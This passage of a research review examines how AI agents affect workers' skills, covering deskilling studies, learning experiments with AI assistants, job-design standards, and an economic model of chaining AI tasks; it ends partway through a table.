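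Three years is a much better test of lasting skill loss than three months, so Okumura's result is strong evidence that occasional use of such a tool doesn't inevitably make doctors worse. The Polish result could still be right, since the centres and their ways of working may have differed. In September 2026, Gan and Gan still described the Polish study as the closest observation of the problem, and said that none of the evidence from medicine or aviation isolates the cause.

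The loss would matter mainly when the tool is off. Across 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. A clinic that always used AI might find more adenomas even if its doctors had become worse at finding them without it. But a three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference between the rates with AI (40.1%) and without it (41.8%).

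### People who did better without the tool

Some workers seem to keep part of the improvement they got from using AI, even when it is unavailable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a call centre where an AI assistant made workers more productive. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that workers who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. If they had only been relying on the assistant, they should have slowed to their old speed or below it.

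This is good evidence that using AI does not always weaken people's skills. But speed doesn't show whether customers got correct answers. The assistant had also helped novices and less skilled workers most, so some of the lasting gain may come from people who were still learning the job, which wouldn't show whether experts keep their skills. The workers also kept handling the chats themselves, whereas someone who gives an agent a whole job and sees only the result has less opportunity to learn from it.

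A better test for experienced people is a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, also described by Yao. AI improved the quality of the drafts they wrote with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than lawyers in the control group, while junior lawyers on average did not. The seniors already knew what a good draft looked like, which may have helped them learn from the AI's versions. But the experiment was short, and these lawyers were still drafting with AI instead of leaving the whole document to it.

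Yao also cites a study with the opposite result, in which recruiters who had a high-quality AI tool paid less attention, deferred to its judgement and stopped improving. Perhaps a very good tool gives people little reason to keep thinking. If so, skills could fade faster as agents improve, even among people whose skills survived an earlier, less reliable model.

Research on older technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second finding is reassuring about general cognition, but a mentally healthy person can still forget a specific skill, such as how to reconcile accounts. Healthier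 people may also be more likely to use technology in the first place.

### Experienced programmers

Margondai and colleagues reviewed the subject in July 2026 and found no causal evidence that AI had made experienced programmers worse at working without it. They found only industry data on code and programmers' own reports, although programmers ought to provide the best evidence because they have used AI heavily for longer than people in most professions.

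Yao comes closest to measuring this, with records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections, and compared those signs with later results. Some users also entered the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which forbid AI and supervise contestants in person.

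Among users who entered neither contest, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly on the website after ChatGPT came out. Users one standard deviation higher on these signs had rating gains about 6% smaller. By contrast, among people who had started on the site in the AI era and reached the collegiate contest, those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI pattern belonged to teams that scored higher without AI, though this result on its own narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

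Yao suggests that the successful contestants used AI to help them practise, while many other users let it solve the problems for them. The records fit that explanation but can't confirm it. People who solve more problems on the first attempt may simply have become better programmers. Contestants also had to pass qualifying rounds without AI, so anyone whose skills had suffered badly would probably not have reached the finals. Most of these people are still building a skill, so the results are weak evidence about a professional who built it ten years ago and now uses it twice a month.

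Nobody yet seems to have a good measurement of whether experienced programmers become worse at diagnosing faults after a year or two of working with agents. Asking them is a poor substitute. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% of pilots believed that automation had weakened their flying, but developers in the trial that Vella and Blincoe cite were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. A company could find out more by saving real faults it has already fixed and asking its programmers to diagnose a different few every six months without an agent. For comparison, it would need some programmers who still did most of their debugging by hand, who may soon be hard to find.

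## Can newcomers learn the hard steps when agents do the easy ones?

The programmer in the invoice job could trace the failed test to an old date format after years of writing and repairing code by hand. Someone who starts the same job today may never get that practice. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about plant operators who would monitor automation without having run a plant. A newcomer has no skill to lose yet, so the problem is skill formation, which means first learning a skill through instruction, practice and feedback.

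### What beginners get from easy work

A junior programmer who wrote the invoice feature by hand might take two days. They would have to read the existing code, which would teach them how the company stores its data. They would run their own code dozens of times and learn within seconds whether it worked. Most mistakes would do little harm, because a colleague would review the change before customers saw it. The programmer would learn a bit while building a feature the company needed.

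*Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "incidental learning" for knowledge that people pick up as a by-product of solving a problem. Developers used to gain it by searching for an answer, comparing alternatives and writing a fix they could justify. Now they can paste an error into an agent and get a working fix in seconds without finding out why it works.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind make the same point about whole professions in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). People in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and companies are likely to give these tasks to agents first. The researchers warn that junior staff would then lack the experience to develop judgement and would be poorly prepared to oversee agents later.

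Yao cites research on a similar problem in surgery. When hospitals adopted surgical robots, the expert at the console could control the procedure with less help from trainees. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, though some trainees found other ways to learn.

The easy work juniors do also pays for their training. If an agent can write the invoice feature in 20 minutes, a company that gives it to a junior for two days is paying mostly for training, and the junior may later take those skills to a competitor. Each company then has a reason to hire people whom other companies have trained, which can't work for long if every company does it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the way juniors acquire skills that nobody has written down.

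The evidence on hiring is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

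The argument also assumes that easy steps teach people what they need for the hard ones. Reading the invoice code probably does, but renaming files teaches almost nothing about diagnosing a fault, and much junior work has always been like renaming files. An agent that took over only that kind of work could give a beginner more time to learn.

### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when programmers use AI on something they don't yet know. They asked 52 programmers to work with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half had no AI. Both groups got written instructions and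 could search the web.

The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that keeps printing the seconds while other parts of the program run and writing a function that looks up records and handles missing ones. They then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find bugs, read code and explain the ideas behind Trio.

The AI users averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01), and people without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). However, all 26 AI users completed both tasks, and four of the others ran out of time.

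The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall scores, but they plausibly suggest that the errors that slowed people down also gave them practice at debugging. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting a function without waiting for it to finish, and the quiz covered the same ideas.

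Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
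| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly more than those without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The two top scorers had the AI write the code, much as the full delegators did, but then asked about it until they understood it. Some people retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, which took longer, but they scored no better.

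These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Someone curious about Trio will probably ask more questions and would also have done well on the quiz without asking any. So the table doesn't show that delegators would learn more if their company made them ask questions.

The main result comes from random assignment, so it doesn't have this problem, but it has other limits. The whole study took about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. The quiz involved no code writing, because Shen and Tamkin did not want small syntax errors to affect the scores. The participants were new to Trio but not to programming. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior. Real beginners might lose more, because they have less knowledge to help them follow the AI's code.

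In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but disputes the finding that AI saved no time. About half of the AI users retyped code, and excluding them, the AI users were 25% faster. He also points out that the model was already old and that people who work faster can do more tasks. If they learn 75% as much from each task, they need a third more tasks to learn the same amount.

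The people who delegated everything in this experiment gained much less time than that. They took 19.5 minutes instead of 23, enough for about 18% more tasks, and their quiz scores were little more than half those of the people without AI. Current agents save far more time, but small amounts of learning may not add up the way Goedecke's sum requires. A junior who has an agent build ten features may learn a lot about the company's product and still not know how to find out why a test fails. Goedecke also suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand.

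Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people who use a chat assistant at least have to think about what to ask. Some participants spent several minutes composing a single question. The experiment didn't include agents, but the participants who delegated fully came closest to using one, and their low scores fit this expectation.

### Students, puzzles and programming contests

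In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students half an hour to solve three short problems in the programming language C. Nearly all the students had a year or less of experience in C. Of the 55 in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
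|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming problems | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the problems | 16 min | 24 min |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the other 26 students. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had apparently learned less to begin with. They had also spent a third less time on the problems, which may explain some of the difference in recall.

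Forgetting a line of code isn't serious, since a programmer can look it up. Some of the recall questions were about general programming concepts, which matter more, but nobody asked the students to write a new program without help. Bergh and colleagues cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python in which AI improved their code but didn't significantly affect what they retained, either immediately or a week later. Their own experiment shows most clearly that a teacher or manager can't judge what a beginner has learned from the quality of work done with AI, since the group that handed in better programs knew less about them.

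In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles, which have the advantage that hardly anyone is an expert at them. The 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They first solved some puzzles alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could ask for help, and then everyone worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and deducted a fraction of a point, with a smaller deduction for one group than for the other.

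In the final round, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and people who had not asked placed 3.86. But people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask. The three randomly assigned groups allow a fairer comparison, and they were about equally accurate at the end. People who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those with no help available. So the help seems to have left people slower but no less accurate.

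People who spent a larger share of their time working on each puzzle before asking for help improved modestly more, but the number of requests they made did not predict improvement. Each extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher predicted accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. The researchers did not assign how long people worked alone, so this association may partly reflect who likes puzzles. The simulated helper gave answers without explaining them, so the experiment is a better guide to delegating than to being taught.

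None of these experiments lasted long enough to follow someone from beginner to expert. Yao's eight years of records from the programming site Codeforces come closer. In those records, signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who reached contests that forbid AI. The difference between the two groups was close to zero for people who entered their first rated contest before 2019, and largest for those who started after GitHub Copilot came out in June 2021.

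This is roughly what one would expect if AI does little harm to people who have already learned the basics but divides beginners into those who use it to practise and those who use it to avoid practising. Yao can't tell whether the successful contestants were naturally more diligent or practised properly because they knew an AI-free contest was coming. If it was the contest, employers could encourage the same kind of practice by setting AI-free tests themselves.

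### When AI teaches

Other experiments have found that people learn more with AI. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. When tested without AI, those who'd previously had an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, enough to move an average person past about 61% of the group without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

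In a larger trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. An AI assessed their attempts and advised them but never did the task, so they could not delegate it. Participants improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

A trial by Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of the same AI with about a thousand high-school students. Students who used an ordinary chat assistant did 48% better on math practice problems than students who practiced without AI, but then 17% worse on an exam. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better on the practice problems, but only about as well on the exam as those who practiced without AI.

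Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. Yao cites research in which this raised their ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to find every move, whereas an agent that writes code replaces the programmer. Chess players also can't use a computer in tournaments.

Fan concludes that the results depend on how much of the thinking the learner does, but calls this a strong candidate, not an established cause. Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of an AI, but not to different amounts of thinking. Many of the studies are also weak. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard.

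Even people doing the same job can respond to AI in opposite ways. In the experiment with patent lawyers, junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average at a later task without it than juniors who had never had it. Yao adds that their scores were more often either good or poor, which the researchers took to mean that AI had sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. A company that looked only at the average would miss both effects.

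### Whether newcomers need the same skills

A beginner in 2026 might do better to learn how to specify a task, divide it among agents and test the result, instead of learning their seniors' skills. Most programmers today have never written the low-level instructions their computers carry out, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them incompetent.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) gives some idea of these new skills through a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible for them. Of those developers, 37% described work that had once been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, mainly building for agents and directing them. Many said they had learned new skills with AI. The survey relied on their own accounts and didn't test what they could do alone, and their employer sells AI coding tools. Even so, being able to attempt unfamiliar work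 gives developers more chances to learn from it.

The comparison with low-level instructions is imperfect. Software translates code into those instructions so reliably that programmers almost never have to check the translation, but agents still make mistakes that somebody has to find. The Microsoft survey concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to developers.

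Shen and Tamkin agree that remembering how to write each command will matter less, which is another reason their quiz left it out. They tested the skills a supervisor of agents would need. The AI users did worst on debugging, the part of the old job that people are most likely to keep for now. Other old skills may well be safe to drop, and debugging could be too if agents become much better than people at finding faults, but a junior hired this year has to be useful before then.

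It also isn't clear that anyone can learn to direct agents well without knowing the work. Bergh and colleagues cite Denny and colleagues' argument that experts get so much from AI because they already know enough to criticise what it produces. A beginner can learn to write a good request fairly quickly, but needs some knowledge of invoices to notice that an agent has left out every one from before 2019.

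### Making people think before they ask

AI companies already offer learning modes that guide people with questions. These modes help only people who choose to use them, and a junior with a deadline can switch to the ordinary version. A ban on AI during practice isn't easy to enforce either. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning.

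Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, left the full answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them. Their 704 participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a test without AI. After each practice problem, some saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in the next problem. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

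| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with the points reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for fewer full answers and did better on the test than AI users who didn't receive it. The points had no significant effect on full-answer requests or test performance. Feedback seems mainly to have interrupted the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it.

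The improvement in test scores is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from slightly worse to more than twice as good. People with feedback also did only about as well as those who had never had AI. In this experiment, AI alone did no significant harm, possibly because the assistant gave a full answer only when someone explicitly asked for one. Fewer than 40% of the people who had AI but no feedback or reward ever asked. Requiring people to ask might protect some of their learning, but agents usually try to do the whole job by default.

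Prompts to reflect don't always work by themselves, because a beginner who doesn't know what is wrong can't get far by thinking harder. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students. Those who received only reflective prompts revised their work less often than those the AI told what to fix, and those who received both revised most.

### Agents that teach and work that teaches

Mehra and colleagues at the consulting company Accenture want a coding agent to keep working at full speed while other agents teach the developer. In their prototype, SHIELD, the coding agent records each change, the reasons for it and the alternatives it considered. A second agent compares this record with a map of what the developer seems to know and picks out an idea that is probably new to them. SHIELD then queues a question about that idea. If the answer reveals a gap, the developer gets a short lesson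 and, later, a second question to check whether the lesson worked.

In the invoice job, SHIELD might ask a junior why the agent had to convert some dates before sorting them. Answering would take a few minutes and concern code the junior is responsible for, which seems better than a general course on dates. But Mehra and colleagues haven't run their planned user studies, so nobody knows whether developers learn from SHIELD. Developers also choose when to answer, and a busy one may let the queue grow for weeks. Reading a good explanation of a fault doesn't give the same practice as finding it, and the experiment with Trio suggests that people learn to debug largely by finding and fixing errors.

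Tomašev and colleagues propose changing who does the work. Their system would track what each junior can do and assign them tasks they could manage with some help but not yet alone. An agent might at first supply a template or do part of the task alongside the junior, then help less as the junior improves. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch agents work. For the invoice feature, a junior might begin by filling in one function in a program the agent had outlined. A few months later, the junior might write the whole feature, with the agent only reviewing it.

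No one has tested this proposal in a trial, and it would be awkward to run. The system has to judge what a junior can do without AI, and it can't tell that from work done with AI, as the students with ChatGPT showed. Juniors might also hide what they don't know if their managers can see the same records. Goedecke suggests a simpler approach, setting aside perhaps a fifth of an engineer's time, or a day a week, for studying the code, much as doctors attend courses. How much of this a company should pay for is a separate decision.

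Routing addresses a problem that the other remedies don't. Under the leftover principle, a failed test reaches a person only after an agent has tried and failed to fix it, so the remaining faults are mostly too hard for a beginner. The agent fixes the ones a beginner could learn from in a minute. Someone has to give a few of these to beginners instead and accept that the repair will take all afternoon.

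## Do the steps left to people add up to a coherent job?

Under the leftover principle, designers decide whether to automate one step at a time, so nobody has to consider what the remaining steps are like as a job. Bainbridge called the result an arbitrary collection of tasks, though it might still make a reasonable job by luck.

A job could be coherent if one person can do all its steps together, if that person has the information and authority each step needs, or if they can see the steps as a whole piece of work. A job can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

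### Can one person do all the steps together?

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) reviewed research on dividing work between people and automation, using many examples from aviation. They concluded that any division should meet five requirements. Each person or machine must be able to perform each of its functions, and to perform them all together under realistic conditions. The division must not demand an unreasonable amount of coordination, and it must fit the way the work unfolds over time. It must also result from deliberate design. A designer who follows the leftover principle deliberately chooses what to automate but not what people will do.

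Someone who can do each step may still be unable to do them all together. Constant overload is obvious, and managers usually fix it quickly, but short peaks are harder to foresee. A fire station needs enough crew for a big fire even though the crew spends much of its time waiting. When an air traffic controller changes a flight's route, the pilots may have to reprogram the autopilot, reply to the controller and find new charts within a few minutes, though none of these tasks is difficult alone.

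So the test should use the worst hour rather than the average day. A designer could list every step that might come up in that hour, including answering agents' questions, and check whether one person could finish them in time. The invoice job passes easily, but a programmer who directs six such jobs might fail when several agents stop at once.

Some steps share the same preparation, so adding up the minutes spent on each one doesn't fully measure the work. Feigh and Pritchett point out that removing one mental task may save little if the person still needs the same knowledge for another. A stray task from a different part of the work can require a lot of preparation of its own. In the invoice job, the agent wrote the code, but the programmer still had to learn how it worked to diagnose the failed test.

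### Does the person have the information and authority?

Feigh and Pritchett describe a coherent role as one whose functions draw on the same information and knowledge. The person in that role can see how the functions serve the goals of the work and adapt them when conditions change. The role also shouldn't put the person and the machine in conflict over the same controls. Their example is a pilot who steers by hand while the automation controls the throttle. When the automation changes the speed, the aircraft's pitch changes too, and the pilot has to correct it. A programmer who edits a file while an agent is rewriting it has a similar problem.

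Feigh and Pritchett also distinguish authority to carry out a function from responsibility for the outcome. A company can give an agent authority, but people generally remain responsible for what it does. If they can't judge its work, they have to trust it, and when that trust is misplaced, others attribute the failure to human error even though the division of work caused it.

A designer could check a job for this by asking what the person needs to know for each step, whether they can find it out in time, and what they can do if they disagree with the agent. The programmer in the invoice job had the authority to refuse the software library, but probably knew little about whether it was safe. When the test failed, they could read all the code and change any of it. The designer could also ask whether the company would blame the person for a mistake they had no way of noticing or preventing.

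These requirements come from earlier studies and from reasoning, and Feigh and Pritchett don't measure how much better a job gets when it meets them. They also warn that some problems appear only in a simulation or in real work, so a job that seems to meet the requirements when analyzed on paper may still fail.

### Is it a whole piece of work?

A job can be manageable and still seem pointless. In *Motivation through the Design of Work*, Hackman and Oldham (1976) define "task identity" as the degree to which a job involves completing a whole, identifiable piece of work with a visible outcome. They expected someone who assembles a complete product to find the work more meaningful than someone who makes a small part of it, other things being equal.

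Task identity is one of five job characteristics in Hackman and Oldham's model. The variety of skills a job requires and its effect on other people also make it meaningful. The model adds these two to task identity, so they can partly make up for a lack of it. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the outcome, and they learn from feedback how well they are doing. Hackman and Oldham expected people to be most motivated when they find the work meaningful, feel responsible for it and know the results.

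A simple test is to ask workers what their steps produce, where the work begins and ends, and whether they see the result. The invoice programmer could answer all three, since the work began with a request and ended with a feature that customers use. But directing an agent may not feel like doing the job. In the experiment by Bergh and colleagues, students who had used ChatGPT regarded a smaller share of their code as their own.

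| Job | Can one person do the steps together? | Do they have the information and authority? | Do they see a whole piece of work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing one agent on the invoice feature | Yes | Mostly, but they know little about the software library | Yes, if directing counts as doing |
| Directing six agents on six features | Not if several stop at once | Less, with six sets of code to learn | Yes, six of them |
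| Approving agents' requests for the whole company | Usually | They can refuse, but seldom know what an action is for | No |
| Repairing only the tests that agents can't fix | Depends on how many fail at once | Yes, after reading the code | Only the repair |

The two narrow jobs at the bottom of the table contain the same kinds of steps as the invoice job. So whether those steps make a coherent job depends partly on how the company divides them among people.

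Hackman and Oldham tested their model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations, and the results supported it. The study compared people in existing jobs, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a company changes a job. People also differ in what they want from work. Hackman and Oldham describe an earlier study in which Turner and Lawrence scored jobs on characteristics they expected workers to like. Workers in small-town factories were more satisfied in high-scoring jobs, but workers in cities were less satisfied. Hackman and Oldham think a person's response to such a job depends a lot on how strongly they want to grow through their work. Some programmers would probably be happy to approve requests all day.

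There is little sound evidence yet on whether people feel that agents have fragmented their work. Software engineers prefer to hand over tests and documentation, which suggests that some losses are welcome, at least when people can choose what to hand over.

### Standards that ask for whole tasks

Some official standards already recommend that designers avoid leaving people with fragments of work. ISO's *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1992), which covers office work with computers, recommends that people be able to recognise their tasks as whole units of work and understand what those tasks contribute. They should also have some say over priority, pace and procedure, and get the chance to develop their skills. The German standards body DIN still lists the standard as current.

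Under the more detailed European standard *Safety of machinery* (2008), a task should have a clear beginning and end, and should include planning and checking as well as carrying out the work. This guidance seems to be aimed at factories where workers only carry out work that others plan and inspect. AI agents tend to create the opposite problem, because they carry out the work and leave the planning and checking to people.

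To allocate functions under the standard, designers may consult a list of what people and machines do better, much like the Fitts list, but they must then check whether the operator's tasks form a meaningful whole. If the tasks don't, the designers must give functions back to the operator, even ones the machine does better. In the invoice job, this might mean letting the programmer write the code that handles dates, although the agent could write it faster.

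This directly contradicts the leftover principle, but designers have a lot of room for interpretation. The standard has no numerical measure of a meaningful whole, and designers who can't meet every objective only have to meet them as far as possible. Because the standard's scope is machinery, a company setting up a coding agent probably has no duty to follow it. BSI's *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* covers work with intelligent autonomous systems, and is meant to prevent both too much work and too little.

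### When AI does several steps in a row

A company that mainly wants to cut costs may divide the work quite differently. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models such a company, whose work is a fixed sequence of required steps. In a manual step, a person does the work without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and its output goes unchecked into the next AI step.

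For example, a data scientist defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist might do the first and last steps by hand, let AI do the middle three, and check only the draft report. These three steps form an AI chain, in which finding the data and building the analysis are automated and drafting the report is augmented.

Let *t* be the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check one attempt at a step, and let *q* be the AI's chance of getting the step right. The person tries again until an attempt succeeds, which takes 1/*q* attempts on average, so the average time for the step is *t*/*q*. If prompting and checking take four minutes and the AI succeeds 80% of the time, the step takes five minutes on average.

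In a chain, every step has to succeed in the same attempt. If failures are independent, the chance of this is the product of all the *q*s, ∏*q*, much as in the O-ring model. The whole chain takes *t*/∏*q* on average, where *t* is now the time to prompt the AI and check the last output.

The person checks one output per attempt, so checking takes the same time per attempt however many steps the chain has. Suppose a step takes four minutes to check and succeeds 90% of the time. The person then spends 4.4 minutes on average to get a successful result. Adding an earlier step that also succeeds 90% of the time raises the average to only 4.9 minutes, because the extra step adds only a greater risk of having to start again.

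### Giving AI a step that people do better

Because of this, giving AI a step that it does badly can save time. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps, here called A, B and C, with their times treated as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
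| C | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the company gives each step to whoever does it in less time, a person does A and B, AI does C, and the total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and the person checks only C, the total is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes.

A person is much better at B than the AI is, but the company gives B to the AI because of A. The AI nearly always gets A right, but checking A takes as long as doing it, so using AI for A saves time only if nobody checks it separately. Putting B in the chain connects A to a later, quicker check. Without A, the company would leave B to the person, because chaining B and C takes 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 for doing B by hand and C with AI.

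The person's job here is rather dismal. The chain succeeds only about a quarter of the time, so the person checks its output nearly four times on average and never does any of the work. Checking the AI's work after B and again after C would bring the total to 16.7 minutes, only about a minute more, because nearly all the saving comes from not checking A.

The change can also come suddenly. In another example, Demirer and colleagues use only steps B and C and let the AI improve gradually. The company doesn't use the AI at all until it gets C right half the time. From then until its success rate on C reaches about 92%, the AI does C, while the person does B and checks C. Then the company chains the two steps, so the AI does both and the person only checks C. The person loses B when the AI gets it right only about 40% of the time, well below the roughly 58% it would need to be worth using on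 B alone.

### The same steps in a different order

Another example has four steps, two of which are hard for AI and have the same times and success rate as B. The other two are easier for AI. Each takes eight minutes by hand and six to check, and AI has a 70% chance of success. Even an easier step isn't worth giving to AI by itself, because checking would take an average of 6/0.7, or about 8.6, minutes, which is longer than doing the step by hand.

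| Order of the steps | Cheapest arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Easier, hard, easier, hard | A person does all four | 28 min |
| Easier, easier, hard, hard | AI does the easier two as a chain, and a person checks once and does the hard two | 24.2 min |

When the two easier steps are next to each other, the person checks them together, which takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 minutes to do them by hand. When a hard step separates them, the company has to either include the hard step in the chain, which would then nearly always fail, or check the easier steps one by one. Neither is worthwhile, so the company doesn't use AI.

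Automation saves less when the steps left to people are scattered through the work than when they are grouped together. A company that only counted how many steps AI could do would expect the same saving in both cases. It might save more by rearranging the work, but the order is often fixed. For example, nobody can analyse data before finding it.

Demirer and colleagues measure this scattering with a fragmentation index. Imagine someone who can foresee which steps the AI would get right on its first attempt. They give each unbroken run of those steps to the AI as a chain, unless doing the run by hand is cheaper, and do every other step in whichever way is cheaper for that step. The index is the expected cost of this plan. If every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least that long by hand, the index is

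Σ(1 − *q*ᵢ) · min(*h*ᵢ, 1/*q*ᵢ) + Σ*q*ᵢ − Σ*q*ᵢ₋₁*q*ᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is the time that step *i* takes by hand. Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It multiplies the success rates of neighbouring steps, so it is largest, and the index lowest, when the steps that AI does reliably are side by side. With the success rates in the four-step example, this sum is 0.63 for the alternating order and 0.79 for the clustered one. The index is only a rough guide to cost. Under these conditions, it lies between a quarter and five quarters of the lowest cost the company could achieve.

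A company that minimises its costs therefore need not follow the leftover principle. In the alternating order, people keep steps that AI could do fairly well, and in the three-step example, AI takes a step that it fails 70% of the time. The company doesn't follow the compensatory principle either, because it doesn't always give a step to whoever does it better. The steps left to people depend partly on which steps happen to be next to each other, and this has nothing to do with whether the remaining steps suit a person.

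### Where one job ends and the next begins

So far, each person's job in the model has been fixed. Over a longer period, the company can also decide which steps belong to the same job. Demirer and colleagues assume that the company has to pay for every skill a job requires, for as long as the whole job takes. For example, a university pays a professor's wage even for the time the professor spends wiping the board. Companies therefore have a reason to split work into narrow jobs that each need few skills.

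But when a job is split, someone has to hand over unfinished work and explain it. A hand-off takes little time after a natural stopping point, such as a signed-off specification, but much longer in the middle of a task, because the next person has to work out what the last one was thinking. So even a company that cares only about cost has some reason to keep steps together when they depend on the same knowledge. This incentive protects part of what Feigh and Pritchett mean by a coherent role, but it doesn't keep a whole piece of work together if the work has a convenient stopping point halfway through.

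A small change in hand-off time can change which grouping of tasks into jobs is cheapest. In an example with three tasks, the cheapest arrangement puts the first two in one job and the third in another, and costs 18 units. Giving each task to a different person costs 18.5. If an AI-written summary shortened the first hand-off from 3 units of time to 2.5, three separate jobs would become cheapest, at 17.

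AI can also encourage broader jobs. If checking work requires less skill than doing it, a broad job becomes cheaper to fill. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

### Does this happen in real work?

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in two sets of data. The first was O\*NET, an American catalogue of occupations with about 18,000 tasks. Anthropic had matched millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks, and the researchers used these matches to identify which tasks AI does. O\*NET doesn't say what order people do the tasks in, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them.

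The second was a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement, from the American Productivity & Quality Center. The center's working groups had listed 13,482 steps in 525 processes, in the order people do them. The catalogue has no information about AI, so the researchers gave a step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task if the match was close enough. Only 15% of the steps had such a match, and the researchers counted the rest as steps that AI neither did nor could do.

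| What the model predicts | O\*NET occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
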